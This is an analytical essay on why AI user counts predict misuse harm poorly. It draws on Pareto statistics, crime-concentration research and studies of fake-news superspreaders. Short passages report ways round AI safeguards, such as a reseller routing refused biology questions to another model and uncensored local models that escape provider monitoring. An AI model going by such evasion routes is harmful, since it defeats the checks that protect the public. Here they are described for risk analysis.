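# Why deployment size predicts harm poorly when a few users cause most misuse

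## What deployment size and misuse harm measure

Deployment size is the number of people or accounts that use an AI system directly in a given period. Lawmakers, regulators and AI companies often treat it as a measure of danger because they expect a system with more users to do more harm. That expectation can be wrong for deliberate misuse, where someone uses the system to hurt others, because a few offenders may cause most of the harm and may gather on services that few people use. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, have more than one billion weekly active users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a single app studio based in China used Claude, the AI model of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to run fake dating profiles that held conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio would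 barely affect a count of users, and a million more people asking ChatGPT for recipes would not increase the number of people the studio deceived.

A law that puts its heaviest duties on the most popular systems is reasonable if harm rises with the number of users, but if a few offenders cause most of it, the law may miss the services they use. Testing has a similar problem, because an experiment on how much AI helps the average participant may reveal little about the few people who would do most of the damage.

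### Users, accounts and operators

European Union lawmakers use the word "reach" for how widely a model is used, and they tie it to the numbers of business users and registered end users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type into a chatbot and developers whose programs call the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. It excludes people who only read AI-written articles, because counting them would put nearly every internet user within the reach of every major model. Those readers belong to the audience, meaning the people who receive harmful output or whom it targets, whether or not they use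 the AI system themselves.

For services with registration, Röttger and colleagues propose counting the users who send more than some number of requests to a model within a set time, such as a month. Everyone above that minimum counts equally, so a student who wants help with an essay adds as much to the total as a fraudster whose software sends a million messages. The proposal leaves out people who run a model on their own machines for their own use, since they would add little to a count in the millions. That omission is sensible for counting users but a bigger gap for measuring misuse, because an offender can download an uncensored model, one altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and never appear in any provider's figures.

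Published user totals can overstate or understate how many people use a model. CTV News reported that the one billion active users OpenAI announced in July 2026 covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* gives more than one billion weekly users for ChatGPT itself. The number of API customers can be much lower than the number of people who use the model, because one customer may be an app with thousands of users of its own.

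An account is one registration with a provider. An operator is the person or organised group behind a misuse campaign. The number of accounts can differ greatly from the number of operators. Anthropic found that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of a campaign to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a smaller example, a network of accounts that posed as one fake dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. In the opposite case, Anthropic traced a single Claude account to a reseller who passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

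This matters for any claim that a few people cause most of the harm. An analyst who counts by account will see Alibaba's campaign as thousands of moderate offenders rather than one large one. The same analyst will mistake the small group of people behind the reseller's account for one very active user. How concentrated misuse appears therefore depends partly on how well investigators can link accounts to the people behind them.

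### Three counts that are easy to confuse

Reporting on AI misuse tends to confuse three numbers: people who use the AI system, people who use the platform where its output spreads, and victims. The Grok episode of early 2026 is an example. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social media platform X. From late December 2025, large numbers of X users asked that account to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

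The 1.8 million figure counts images, not the people who requested them, the X users who saw them, or the women in them. One person may have requested hundreds of images, and one woman may appear in dozens. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals. That is about eleven videos per person. No comparable ratio exists for Grok, so the comparison shows that Grok produced far more material but not how many more people it harmed.

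Grok is also a case where a large platform plainly mattered. The bot had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk promoted the image feature on December 31, so output rose about fourteenfold after the promotion. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, told the Times that earlier "nudifying" tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. X put the tool in front of a great many people and gave its output an audience. We can't tell from the image count whether many users made a few pictures each or a smaller group made most of them.

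In other cases the number of users is far smaller than the number of people affected. Anthropic found that one Claude subscriber in Mali, probably an independent consultant, had used the model to build a surveillance platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The subscriber counts as one person in Anthropic's user statistics. The number of people monitored is below 25 million because some hold several SIM cards, and the number of victims in any narrow sense is smaller still because the service will act against only some of the people it can watch. The finished platform runs on local models, so its daily use adds nothing to Claude's deployment size.

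The same person can be counted as both a user and a victim. The people whom the dating apps deceived were typing messages to Claude without knowing it, which made them users under the definition that Röttger and colleagues use.

Surveys can count victims directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% of respondents, or roughly 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. This figure is probably a better measure of harm than any count of images. But it includes no information about the offenders, who could be 350 former partners and classmates or a much smaller number of prolific strangers.

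### Deliberate misuse and diffuse harm

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. They contrast misuse with mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use more loosely, as using something to cause harm on purpose. The two definitions can classify the Grok case differently, because X took more than a week to restrict the image feature and it is debatable whether the early requests went against the developer's intent. The women in the pictures were harmed under either definition, so the looser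 one seems better for counting harm.

AI systems do not cause all the harm that follows their misuse. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other tools available. A swindler who would have sent the same letters to the same people anyway gets no uplift from a chatbot, however much he uses it. Anthropic divides uplift into speed, scale and depth, and compares the harm done with AI to the harm done without it. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter baseline for the related idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing models and other technologies. The baseline matters because offenders can switch models. Anthropic found one reseller platform that automatically sent a competitor's model the biology questions Claude would refuse. Uplift can also be small when the subject is alarming. In another case, a researcher, whom Anthropic does not accuse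 of intending harm, spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Safety filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical.

Some harm occurs without anyone misusing the model. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it. Each conversation has little effect, but the effects add up across millions of users. Suppose such a chatbot changes the opinion of one user in a thousand. It would then change ten minds among ten thousand users and a million among a billion. The number of users predicts this kind of harm very well, because each user carries roughly the same small risk and total harm therefore grows in proportion to the number of users. The same is true of a model that reinforces gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or one that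 gets climate science slightly wrong.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises experimental evidence for the nudge from Fisher and colleagues (2025). In their study, chatbots with a partisan bias moved people's policy opinions and budget choices towards the bias, even when it ran against the participant's own party. Prior knowledge about AI protected people only weakly, and recognising the bias did little to help. Bengio and colleagues caution that the size of the effect on each user is much less certain outside the laboratory, but whatever it is, more users will multiply it.

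Röttger and colleagues think that wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so its harms are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities. They also think that the harms from wide use are almost certainly happening already. These harms arise from ordinary use, whereas the dangers of highly capable models depend more on malicious intent. A measure of reach that ignores what users are doing is therefore suited to the harms it was meant to measure.

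Deliberate misuse lacks that regularity. Its total harm is the sum of what each operator causes, and one operator may harm nobody while another harms tens of thousands of people. One additional capable operator could therefore double the total, even though a million more harmless users would not change it. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up much of the total, and the case against relying on user counts is strongest for such distributions. Whether a given kind of misuse is heavy-tailed has to be established from data. The Grok case is a reason not to assume it, because each request took a few seconds and the requests may well have come from a large number of users.

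### Stand-ins for harm

Nobody observes all of the harm, so researchers count something close to it. For sexual deepfakes that is usually images, and the count depends heavily on who does it. The Times used AI models to find sexualised images of women and conservatively estimated 1.8 million, or 41% of Grok's posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted images of men and children. It judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised and scaled that up to about three million. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in that sample. The Center did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people, which have identifiable victims, with pictures that Grok generated from text alone, which do not.

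Other observers reported far smaller numbers. Indicator reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in one 24-hour period, and that the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one nonconsensual image a minute on December 31, a rate that would produce about 1,440 in a day. The Times estimate averages 200,000 a day. Different dates explain part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from how many of the posts each observer could see and what each counted. All of these figures cover only public posts on X, not what people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

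The usual proxy for harm from propaganda is the number of posts or shares, which leaves out whether anyone believed them. Experiments get closer to the harm by measuring changes of opinion, and several have found that a conversation with an AI system shifts stated attitudes by ten percentage points or more. But attitudes are also a proxy, and research in other fields has shown that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always match. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore measured both and found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well, so the worry that persuasion changes only opinions looks weaker in this case.

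Money lost is the natural measure for fraud and seems firmer, but it depends on victims coming forward. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-enabled fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm, and that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Money lost also leaves out distress, and by this measure a large loss for a wealthy company counts for more than a small one that empties somebody's savings. Counting the people an operator contacted avoids the reporting problem but doesn't distinguish those who lost a great deal from those who stopped replying after two messages. For the dating apps, Anthropic reports 25,000 conversation partners, which gives a fairly clear idea of the scale of the deception, but it gives no figure for losses from which to judge the damage.

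Case reports from AI companies are also selective. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found and warns that they are not typical misuse. They are good evidence of how much a single operator can do, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of all misuse such operators account for, because they leave out the ordinary cases.

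## When user numbers predict total harm, and when they do not

The usual model for a heavy-tailed quantity is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced to describe incomes. Applied to misuse, it gives the chance that one person causes more than some amount of harm x as

P(harm > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest amount anyone causes and α is the tail exponent, the number that determines how fast large values become rare. If α is 2, people who cause ten times as much harm are a hundred times rarer. If α is 1 they are only ten times rarer, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

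The exponent also fixes the top share, meaning the part of a total that comes from a stated fraction of users. People who cause more than x make up (m/x)^α of the population and, when α is above 1, cause (m/x)^(α−1) of the harm. Eliminating x from these two expressions gives a formula that Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives for wealth, using an exponent larger by one. The top fraction p of people holds

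top share = p^(1−1/α)

of the total. At an α of 1 or below the distribution has an infinite mean, and the formula no longer applies.

The exponent α can be very close to 1 on social media. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) found that 0.3% of a panel of US voters accounted for 80% of the fake news the panel shared. Setting 0.003^(1−1/α) equal to 0.8 gives 1−1/α = ln 0.8 / ln 0.003, or about 0.038, which makes α about 1.04. For comparison, the familiar "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of people hold four fifths of the total, has an exponent of 1.16.

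| Tail exponent α | Share held by the top 1% | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum | Data needed for a tenfold gain in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 84% | 26 | about 10^26 times as much |
| 1.16 | 53% | 7 | about 10^7 times as much |
| 1.5 | 22% | 3 | 1,000 times as much |
| 3 | 5% | 1.5 | 100 times as much |

The last column concerns averages. With well-behaved data, the error of an average shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data makes the average ten times as precise. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) deals with distributions whose tails are too heavy for this rule. For an α between 1 and 2, the error of a sum grows in the long run as n^(1/α), so the error of the average shrinks as n^(1/α−1). When α is 1.04, that is n^(−0.038), and making the average ten times as precise takes about 10^26 times as much data. With a billion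 users, the error would still be a little under half of what it is with one.

Averages settle this slowly because very few people account for most of the total. At an exponent of 1.04, the mean is 26 times the minimum, yet half of people fall below twice the minimum and about 97% fall below the mean. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the proportion below the mean at 92% for the 80/20 pattern. An estimate of harm per user from a sample of ordinary size would probably miss the worst offenders and therefore be too low.

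The factor of 10^26 should not be taken literally, because it comes from fitting a curve to a single point. A Pareto distribution assigns everyone at least the minimum m, but fewer than 2% of the Twitter panel shared three or more fake news links. If we exclude everyone who shared fewer than three, the heaviest sharers make up about 17% of those who remain, and α could be as high as 1.14. A tenfold gain would then require about 10^8 times as much data. Changing only whom we count lowers the factor by eighteen orders of magnitude, though that much data is still unattainable in practice.

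Real activity also has limits. A person can post only so many messages in a day, and the number of people they defraud cannot exceed the population. Any such limit makes the mean finite, so averages eventually settle at the normal rate, though perhaps only in samples larger than anyone will ever have. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, nevertheless defend infinite-mean models for quantities that have a maximum, such as financial losses. These models often fit the observed data better, and imposing a cap can produce variable or misleading results. Newman is more cautious, pointing out that a power law (the general name for distributions with a Pareto-like tail) is only one of several models for very uneven data. For example, forest fire sizes span six orders of magnitude, but the largest fires seem to be rarer than a power law predicts.

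### Why heavy tails are not enough

The number of users can still be a good guide to total harm when a few users cause most of it. Suppose every service draws its users at random from one population, in which the average person causes a finite amount of harm μ. A service with N users then has an expected harm of N × μ, however harm is distributed across people. Gómez-Liévano, Vysotsky and Lobo (2018) make the same argument about the total wages of cities in *The Urban Wage Premium*. A city with λ times as many workers has an expected total exactly λ times as large, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

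The main objection to the argument against user counts is a good one. Expected harm still grows in proportion to the number of users, even if a few extreme offenders cause nearly all of it. A service with 100 million users is two thousand times as likely as one with 50,000 to contain any given offender, so its expected harm is also two thousand times as large. A regulator who knew nothing else about the two services would be right to look at the larger one first.

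Because of luck, actual harm totals vary around the expected ones. With an exponent near 1, the same service might look harmless one year and very harmful the next. But luck would hardly ever outweigh a 2,000-fold difference in user numbers. With random draws from a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.04, the chance that the service with 50,000 users ends up with more harm than the one with 100 million is less than one in 10,000.

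Counting users matters even more when tails are heavier still. When α is below 1, the expected total is infinite, so we use the typical total instead. The largest of n draws is roughly the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n, which for a Pareto distribution is m × n^(1/α). When α is below 1, draws of about this size make up most of the total, so the typical total also grows as n^(1/α), which is faster than n. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of α of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in companies. At 0.65, ten times as many incidents would typically bring about 35 times the loss.

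*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves a stronger result for independent draws from a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean. The average of several draws is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as a single draw is. An insurer that spreads its money over many such risks therefore makes a large loss more likely, the reverse of the usual effect of diversification. If harm from users of an AI service followed the same pattern, harm per user would tend to rise with the number of users. However, the published exponents describe the size of each loss, not the harm each user causes, so they do not establish that misuse behaves this way.

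Harm can also appear to grow faster than the number of users because samples are small. Gómez-Liévano and colleagues study the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a normal curve. Its mean is always finite, so the expected total is proportional to group size. But a small group usually lacks the rare extreme person whom a large group usually includes, so the observed average rises with group size even though every group comes from the same distribution. They show that this happens when the smallest group has fewer than e^(σ²/2) members, where σ² is the variance of the logarithm. With a σ of 4, that is about 3,000 people.

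A test of this used the wages of more than six million Colombian workers in over five hundred municipalities. In random samples of 1% of the workers or fewer, larger municipalities appeared to pay a 7% premium. Shuffling the workers between municipalities, while keeping each municipality's size the same, also produced a 7% premium. An analyst could run the same check on AI services by shuffling their users at random. If harm per user still rose with size, the users' choice of service could not explain the increase.

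### Harm per user differs between services

The objection relies on every service drawing from the same population, and this is the assumption to doubt. People choose which AI system to use, and an operator whom one provider refuses can go to another. To see what this does to the prediction, write the total harm on a service as

H = N × r

where N is its deployment size and r is the harm per user. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log H = log N + log r. If N and r are independent, their variances add, and the share of the variation in log harm that log size explains is

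Var(log N) / (Var(log N) + Var(log r)).

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for log size and 2 for log harm per user. In base-10 logarithms, services then typically differ from the middle of the range by a factor of 10 in size and a factor of 100 in harm per user. Size explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in log total harm. If both logarithms follow a normal curve, the larger of two randomly chosen services causes more total harm about 65% of the time. If the standard deviations were swapped, size would explain 80% of the variation, and the larger service would cause more total harm about 85% of the time.

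Expected harm is still proportional to size in this example as long as r is independent of N, so a service with ten times as many users has ten times the harm on average. A rule based on user numbers would therefore be right on average but wrong about many individual services. How much that matters depends on the consequences of the mistakes, which the variance formula does not cover.

How well deployment size predicts harm also depends on which services one compares. In a list that runs from hobby projects with a few hundred users to chatbots with a billion, log size varies enormously, so size may predict harm well even if harm per user varies a lot. Among a few very large services that typically differ in size by a factor of only two, the standard deviation of log size is about 0.3. If harm per user varied as much as before, size would explain about 2% of the variation in harm among them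 and could be nearly useless for ranking them.

A small service is more dangerous than a large one only if harm per user falls steeply as size rises. Suppose one service has 100 million users, one in 10 million of whom is an abusive operator, and another has 50,000 users, one in 500 of whom is. The large service has 10 abusive operators and the small one has 100. If every operator does the same amount of harm, the small service causes ten times as much harm with 1/2,000 as many users. A rule that applied only to services with more than a million users would cover 10 of the 110 operators.

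The rates in this example are invented. The large service has two thousand times as many users, so the small one has more total abuse only if its rate of abuse is more than two thousand times as high. In the example, it is twenty thousand times as high. A difference that large would be implausible between two mainstream chatbots with similar rules. It is more plausible between a mainstream chatbot and a site that exists to make sexual images of people without their consent, since most of that site's users may have come to abuse it.

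The assumption that all operators do equal harm may also be wrong. Operators on a large platform may reach a larger audience, as the Grok case suggests, and if each of the 10 harmed ten times as many people as each of the 100, the two totals would be equal. A large platform may also tempt people into abuse who would never have looked for a special tool. In either case, harm per user would rise with size, so total harm would grow faster than the number of users. Whether either effect occurs may well differ between fraud, propaganda and sexual deepfakes.

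### When rare events look concentrated

A few users can also appear to cause most of the harm on a service when every user is equally likely to cause it. Suppose a service has 10,000 identical users and 100 incidents occur in a month. The incidents can involve at most 100 people, so at most 1% of users account for 100% of the harm. The top-share formula gives an α of 1 for these numbers, a heavier tail than the Twitter figure implies, even though the users are identical. Chance can also create apparent repeat offenders, since there is a 39% probability that at least one of these users causes two or more incidents.

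Criminologists know this problem well because they often study crime by street segment, and a city has far more segments than serious crimes. *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020) gives the example of New York, which had 295 homicides in 2018 and about 119,000 street segments. Even if every homicide had happened on a different segment, 0.25% of segments would have accounted for all of them. *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) returns to a 1989 study in which Sherman and colleagues traced all 4,166 robbery calls in Minneapolis to 2.2% of the city's addresses. Those calls were less concentrated than the figure suggests, because 4,166 calls could have come from at most 3.6% of addresses.

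Researchers often summarise concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every place has the same amount of crime and approaches 1 when a single place has all of it. Bernasco and Steenbeek imagine ten places with one crime each, which gives a Gini of 0. If we delete five of the crimes at random, the Gini rises to 0.5 and four of the places have 80% of the crime, although nothing about the places has changed. Bernasco and Steenbeek therefore propose comparing the actual distribution with the most equal one possible for that number of crimes, which brings the coefficient in this example back to 0. They suggest using the same correction for offenders and victims.

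Their benchmark is probably still too strict, because random incidents are not spread evenly. Chalfin and colleagues make this point about an older correction, which leaves out places with no crime. They scattered 1,000 simulated crimes at random over 1,000 street segments and then dropped the empty ones. Of the remaining segments, 12% had a quarter of the crimes and 34% had half. The older correction would count this as concentration, even though the simulation contained none.

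They solve this by comparing the real pattern with a random one. If a quarter of the crimes would fall on 10% of segments by chance, but actually fall on 4%, they call the difference of six percentage points marginal concentration. With this measure, they found that most types of crime in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia are concentrated, but less than earlier research had suggested. They reject another method, which ranks places by the previous year's crime and measures the top places' share of this year's crime, because it mixes concentration with persistence. That objection seems less serious for misuse, because a provider deciding whom to watch would want to know whether the same accounts keep offending.

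*Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?* (Prieto Curiel, 2019) simulated 10,000 populations, giving everyone within a population the same risk of suffering crime. Most of the common measures still indicated concentration. As crime became rarer, the share suffered by the top 10% of victims rose to 100%. The Rare Event Concentration Coefficient, introduced in *A measure of the concentration of rare events* (Prieto Curiel and Bishop, 2016), performed best. It treats the population as a mixture of groups with different underlying rates, estimates those rates from the counts, and calculates how unequal they are. It stayed close to zero throughout the simulation, correctly indicating almost no concentration. Prieto Curiel co-invented the measure, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

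The Twitter figure passes this kind of check easily. Panel members shared about one fake news link each, on average, during the study. If they had all been equally likely to share, the top 0.3% would have accounted for less than 2% of the links by chance, but they accounted for 80%. But with rare and severe misuse, a tiny fraction of users will always account for every case. If a provider finds a dozen serious cases a year among hundreds of millions of users, that fraction alone is no evidence that those users were more likely to offend than the rest.

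### From one service to many

Suppose an analyst has accounted for the rarity of harmful events and shown that 0.3% of a service's users cause 80% of its harm. This finding describes how harm is distributed within one service, but predicting harm from deployment size requires knowing how total harm differs between services. Even if the top 0.3% of users caused 80% of the harm at each of ten services, harm per user could be identical across them, which would make the largest service the most harmful, or it could differ a thousandfold.

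Pooling the services does not solve the problem. If each of the 100 users of one service causes one incident, and each of the 100 users of another causes nine, harm is spread equally within each service, and the top half of its users accounts for half of its incidents. In the combined data, the top half of users accounts for 90%. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might blame a few bad individuals, when the whole difference is between the services.

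Taleb and Douady (2014) show in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* that top shares measured in samples from heavy-tailed distributions are too low on average and rise with sample size. A large service would therefore tend to show a higher top share than a small one even if their users behaved identically. Scarce events have the opposite effect, making concentration look greater than it is, and an analyst can't assume that the two errors cancel.

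*The scaling of crime concentration in cities* (Oliveira, Bastos-Filho and Menezes, 2017) divided 25 places in the United States and the United Kingdom into areas of equal population and measured how unevenly crime was spread across them. In the 19 American cities, it found no detectable relation between a city's population and the concentration of its crime, although larger cities had more crime in total. Nineteen cities are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but knowing how concentrated crime was in one of these cities would still have been little help in guessing its total. Within cities, Chalfin and colleagues found that crime was least concentrated in the neighbourhoods that had the most of it.

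Comparisons between cities also give some support to predicting harm from user numbers. Oliveira and colleagues note that crime generally grows faster than a city's population, though the result depends on where researchers draw the city's boundary and which statistical model they choose. In *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010) argue that a per-person rate mixes the general effect of size, which all cities share, with local conditions specific to each. An AI service's abuse rate may likewise combine an effect of size with the effects of its own rules and customers. But cities are probably a poor guide to whether abuse rates rise or fall with size. Few people move house to escape the police, whereas an operator can change AI provider in minutes, so offenders can gather far more easily where the rules are loosest.

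Account-level records from one company can show what share of misuse comes from its top few users, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues had such records for Twitter. They state that nobody knows how widely people use the same strategy on other platforms. To learn whether deployment size predicts harm, a researcher would need the number of users and the total harm for many services, all counted the same way. If size explained 20% of the variation in harm, a study would need about 37 services to have an 80% chance of detecting any relation. The sample would have to include small services, because the two sides of the argument make different predictions about them.

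## Account-level studies of false news and propaganda

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues followed 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter (now X) from August to November 2020, the months around the presidential election, and found that 0.3% of them shared 80% of the panel's fake news. Researchers had matched voter records to Twitter profiles by name and place for the panel, keeping a match only if nobody else in that city or state had the same name. Each account therefore represents one real person, which largely avoids the problem of distinguishing accounts from the people who operate them. The method also excludes campaigns that invent identities, since invented people are not on the electoral roll.

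The researchers classified links by site rather than by story, counting a link as fake news if it led to a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks the editorial processes that keep news accurate. They took their list of such sites from earlier hand labelling and extended it with ratings from NewsGuard, whose journalists score news sites on nine criteria. This approach works for millions of links, but unreliable sites also publish true stories. *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) describes a check of 50 links to these sites. Fact-checkers had refuted the main claim in 17 of them, compared with one of 50 links to other sites. The true proportion of false stories is probably higher, because many never attract a fact-checker. Still, "fake news" in this study means news from unreliable publishers, whether or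 not a given story was false.

The 0.3% were 2,107 people, whom the researchers call supersharers. For political news from other sources, 11,199 people accounted for 80% of the shares, more than five times as many. The researchers used a language model to sort the panel's tweets into topics and found that fake news was more concentrated than 99% of them. It was also more concentrated than topics with a similar number of tweets or sharers.

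An average supersharer posted 2.8 links to fake news a day, while the average panel member posted about one every hundred days. Supersharers also posted about 13 links a day to ordinary political news, so fake news made up less than a fifth of their political links. The heaviest sharers in August also posted two thirds of the panel's fake news over the next three months.

About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one supersharer. For the average follower, supersharers supplied 24.4% of the fake news available from the accounts they followed, and 11.3% of followers had no other source of it. These are estimates of what people could have seen, because Twitter did not publish what appeared on each person's screen. The panel covers only about 3% of adult Twitter users in the United States, so equally prolific people outside it may have supplied some of the remaining 75.6%.

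Most supersharers seem to have posted by hand. At most 7.1% were automated accounts. Supersharers posted at the same times of day as other people and seldom used scheduling apps. Retweets made up 74.7% of the average supersharer's posts, and original tweets only about 6%. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues can't rule out subtler automation, but retweeting by hand dozens of times a day is a simpler explanation. They also don't know whether supersharers meant to mislead anyone. Some may have believed every story they shared, in which case their sharing would not count as deliberate misuse.

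### Sharers, original posters and bots

Measured concentration was even higher in the 2016 election. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) found that 0.1% of a panel of 16,442 accounts, or about 16 people, posted 79.8% of the panel's links to fake news. The smaller panel doesn't explain the higher figure, because small samples tend to understate the share that comes from the top accounts. But 16 people are too few to show that concentration fell between the two elections.

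In the same panel, the top 1% of those who shared any political links posted 49% of all political links and 82% of the fake ones. Knowing how much each person posted would therefore have been enough to find most of the fake news. The heaviest sharers of fake news tweeted a median of 71 times a day, compared with about once every ten days for the median panel member.

Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many of their heaviest sharers were "cyborgs", people who used software to post for them. Earlier research had given bots a large role. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018) used the detection tool Botometer, which labelled 6% of accounts that shared low-credibility articles as bots and attributed 31% of the tweets to them. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues tried a version of the same tool on their supersharers. When they read the tweets of accounts with high bot scores,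 only about 7% looked automated. The tool may do better on a general sample, because a panel of matched voters contains few bots. Still, it seems to misclassify very active people as bots, which makes the 2018 estimate less convincing.

These studies credit each retweet to the person who made it. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, credit it to the author of the original post instead. If a television host posts a link and 1,000 people retweet it once each, sharing looks widespread by the first method, while the second attributes all of it to the host. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone estimating what share of the problem a few people cause needs to specify which method they used.

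DeVerna and colleagues took a 10% sample of public tweets from January to October 2020 and kept those that linked to any of 738 low-credibility sources. They ranked accounts by their behaviour in the first two months, then measured how many retweets of such links each account attracted in the next eight. One ranking used a version of the h-index from academic publishing, in which an account scores 100 if at least 100 of its low-credibility posts got at least 100 retweets each. The top ten accounts drew over 34% of the retweets in the later period. The top 1,000, about 0.25% of the accounts active in this network, drew between 73% and 78%.

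Ranking accounts by follower count worked much worse. The ten most popular accounts that had posted any low-credibility link contributed almost nothing to the later total, presumably because most of them rarely posted such links. Yet among the 250 accounts that DeVerna and colleagues examined closely as superspreaders, those with more followers tended to spread more (rank correlation 0.42).

The superspreaders included political commentators, unreliable news outlets and their editors, and the official accounts of both main US parties, but also accounts with only about 14,000 followers. For a typical superspreader chosen by h-index, only 7% of the links posted went to low-credibility sources. In *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2023), verified accounts were under 6% of those posting low-credibility vaccine content but received about 34% of the retweets. *Predicting,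 Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) compared people who create widely shared posts with "amplifiers", who mainly pass on other people's posts, and found that the creators dominated the top of its rankings of misinformation spreaders.

*Too Little, Too Late* (2025) reports that 77.6% of the people who retweeted misinformation about the Russo-Ukrainian war did so only once, and interprets this as a sign of broad interest. The finding is still compatible with a few users doing most of the sharing, because the figure is a proportion of people, not of retweets. A large majority of one-time sharers is normal in a heavy-tailed distribution, and the remaining 22.4% could have made most of the retweets. The figure does show that superspreaders depend on a large number of people who each help them a little.

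### Exposure and changed minds

A shared post has to reach somebody and then affect them before it does harm. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested both steps for the Russian campaign of 2016 in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. The researchers surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, asked them afterwards how they had voted, and collected the posts of every account those users followed.

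Supply and exposure were both very uneven. One percent of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in people's timelines. The top 1% of respondents received 70% of that content, and the top 10% received 98%. Exposure to posts by national news media was less concentrated, with the top 1% of respondents receiving 24%. Strong Republicans got about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Even in the final month, when the campaign was busiest, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

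Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. They could rule out an association larger than a fifth of a standard deviation for all but one of the 18 measures. In their model of the vote, exposure lowered support for Donald Trump by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. That is compatible with no effect, but a change of three quarters of a point could decide the result in a close state.

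The result depends heavily on who saw the posts. About 15 respondents received 70% of the exposure in their timelines, so the study had few heavily exposed people, and many of those were probably committed Republicans who had little room to move towards Trump. Eady and colleagues accept that the same posts might have affected other readers differently. The study was also observational, with no random assignment of posts. The experiments in which AI systems shifted attitudes by ten points or more do not directly contradict this result, because their participants held a conversation with the system, while Twitter users may have scrolled past the posts without reading them.

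If harm is measured by changed votes, the Russian campaign may have done very little, even if the busiest 1% of its accounts were responsible for 89% of it. Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility that the campaign did most damage by convincing Americans that it had worked, which would weaken trust in elections. This harm would come mainly from news about the campaign, so a count of posts or exposures would miss it.

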